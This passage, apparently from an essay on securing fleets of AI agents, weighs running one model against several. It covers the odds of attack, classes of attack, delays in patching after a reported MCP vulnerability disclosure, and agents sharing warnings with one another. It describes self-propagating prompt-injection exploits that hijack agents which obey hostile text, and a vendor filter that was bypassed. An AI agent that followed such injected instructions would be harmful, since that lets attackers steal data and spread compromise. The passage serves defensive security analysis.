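Adding models gives an attacker more chances to find one that fails. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of having a working payload for any given model, independent of the others. The table compares a population that runs one model with one split evenly among five.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some agents are vulnerable | 10% | 41% |
| Average share of agents that are vulnerable | 10% | 10% |
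| Chance that every agent is vulnerable | 10% | 0.001% |

Which row matters most depends on the harm. In the firm from the first section, all hundred assistants can read the customer list, so a thief needs to control only one of them. For that theft, five models are about four times as dangerous as one. If infection doesn't spread and each infected agent does a separate, limited amount of damage, the average loss is the same with five models as with one. If the firm mainly fears losing every agent at once, five models are much safer, though less so than the table suggests, because it optimistically assumes that the models' weaknesses are independent. If one attacker in fifty has a payload that works on all five models, the chance that every agent is vulnerable is at least 2%, which is 2,000 times the figure in the table.

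Birman and Schneider's workshop reached a similar view by dividing attacks into three classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a system is set up, technology attacks exploit flaws in the software, and trust attacks exploit trust between machines. According to Schneider, uniform systems are better against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. They are worse against technology attacks, because one flaw affects them all. Diversity is a disadvantage against trust attacks. Machines on an internal network usually trust one another, so an attacker can break into the weakest type and use it to reach the rest.

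A self-propagating exploit combines elements of all three. It needs a model that will follow its instructions, which is a flaw in the technology, and it benefits when agents trust each other's reports. It may also depend on a careless configuration, such as leaving the sandbox off. Diversity helps with only the first. For trust attacks, the workshop recommended giving each machine only the access it needs and not trusting a machine just because it is on the same network. Both measures can be used with one model or several.

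In their 2009 article, Birman and Schneider argued for uniform systems with automatic variation because of how attackers react. Attackers exploit simple configuration mistakes as long as they work, and turn to harder attacks only when defenders have removed those mistakes. Uniformity removes the mistakes, and the variation protects against the harder attacks. Their argument depended on configuration mistakes being the main weakness at the time, but the workshop participants had seen no data on whether this was true.

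Only half of that advice carries over easily to agents. An operator can give every agent the same careful configuration, but randomised prompts, as the previous section explained, are a weaker defence than the randomised memory layouts the advice referred to.

### Patches and warnings

A varied population also takes longer to repair. The MCP disclosure suggests how long repairs can take when many developers have to act separately. OX Security made more than thirty reports to individual projects, and its published table lists ten affected products, only three of them as patched. The developers of LangFlow, a tool for building agents, took more than two months to acknowledge the report. The developers of Flowise, another tool, had already added their own filter, but OX Security bypassed it in a single step. OX argued that one change to the official kits would have protected everyone who used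 them.

These were independent developers, and one firm could coordinate its own repairs better, but it would still depend on several suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 70% chance of issuing a fix within a month, a firm that uses five has only a 17% chance of having all five fixes by then. On average 70% of its agents would be safe, the same as for a firm with one supplier, but an attacker can look for the unsafe ones. The firm's own fixes take longer too. A new warning in the system prompt may work on one model and make another refuse legitimate requests, so the firm has to test it on each.

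Uniform systems can also help protect one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program should share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and that any copy that detects one should notify the others. Each warning is relevant to every copy because they can all fail in the same way. A mixed population of agents could also share warnings, because a hostile text can be recognised on any model once someone has identified it. It might even detect attacks sooner, if an agent that resists the text reports it while its neighbours are obeying it.

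A mixed population also helps once the operator knows about an attack. If the weakness is in one of five models, the operator can switch off a fifth of the agents and keep the rest working until the supplier issues a fix. An operator with a single model has to either stop everything or keep running agents that an attacker can control. To benefit from the mix, the operator needs prompts that it has already tested on the other models and spare capacity on those models. If the weakness is in a protocol that all five models use, the operator faces the same choice as one with a single model.
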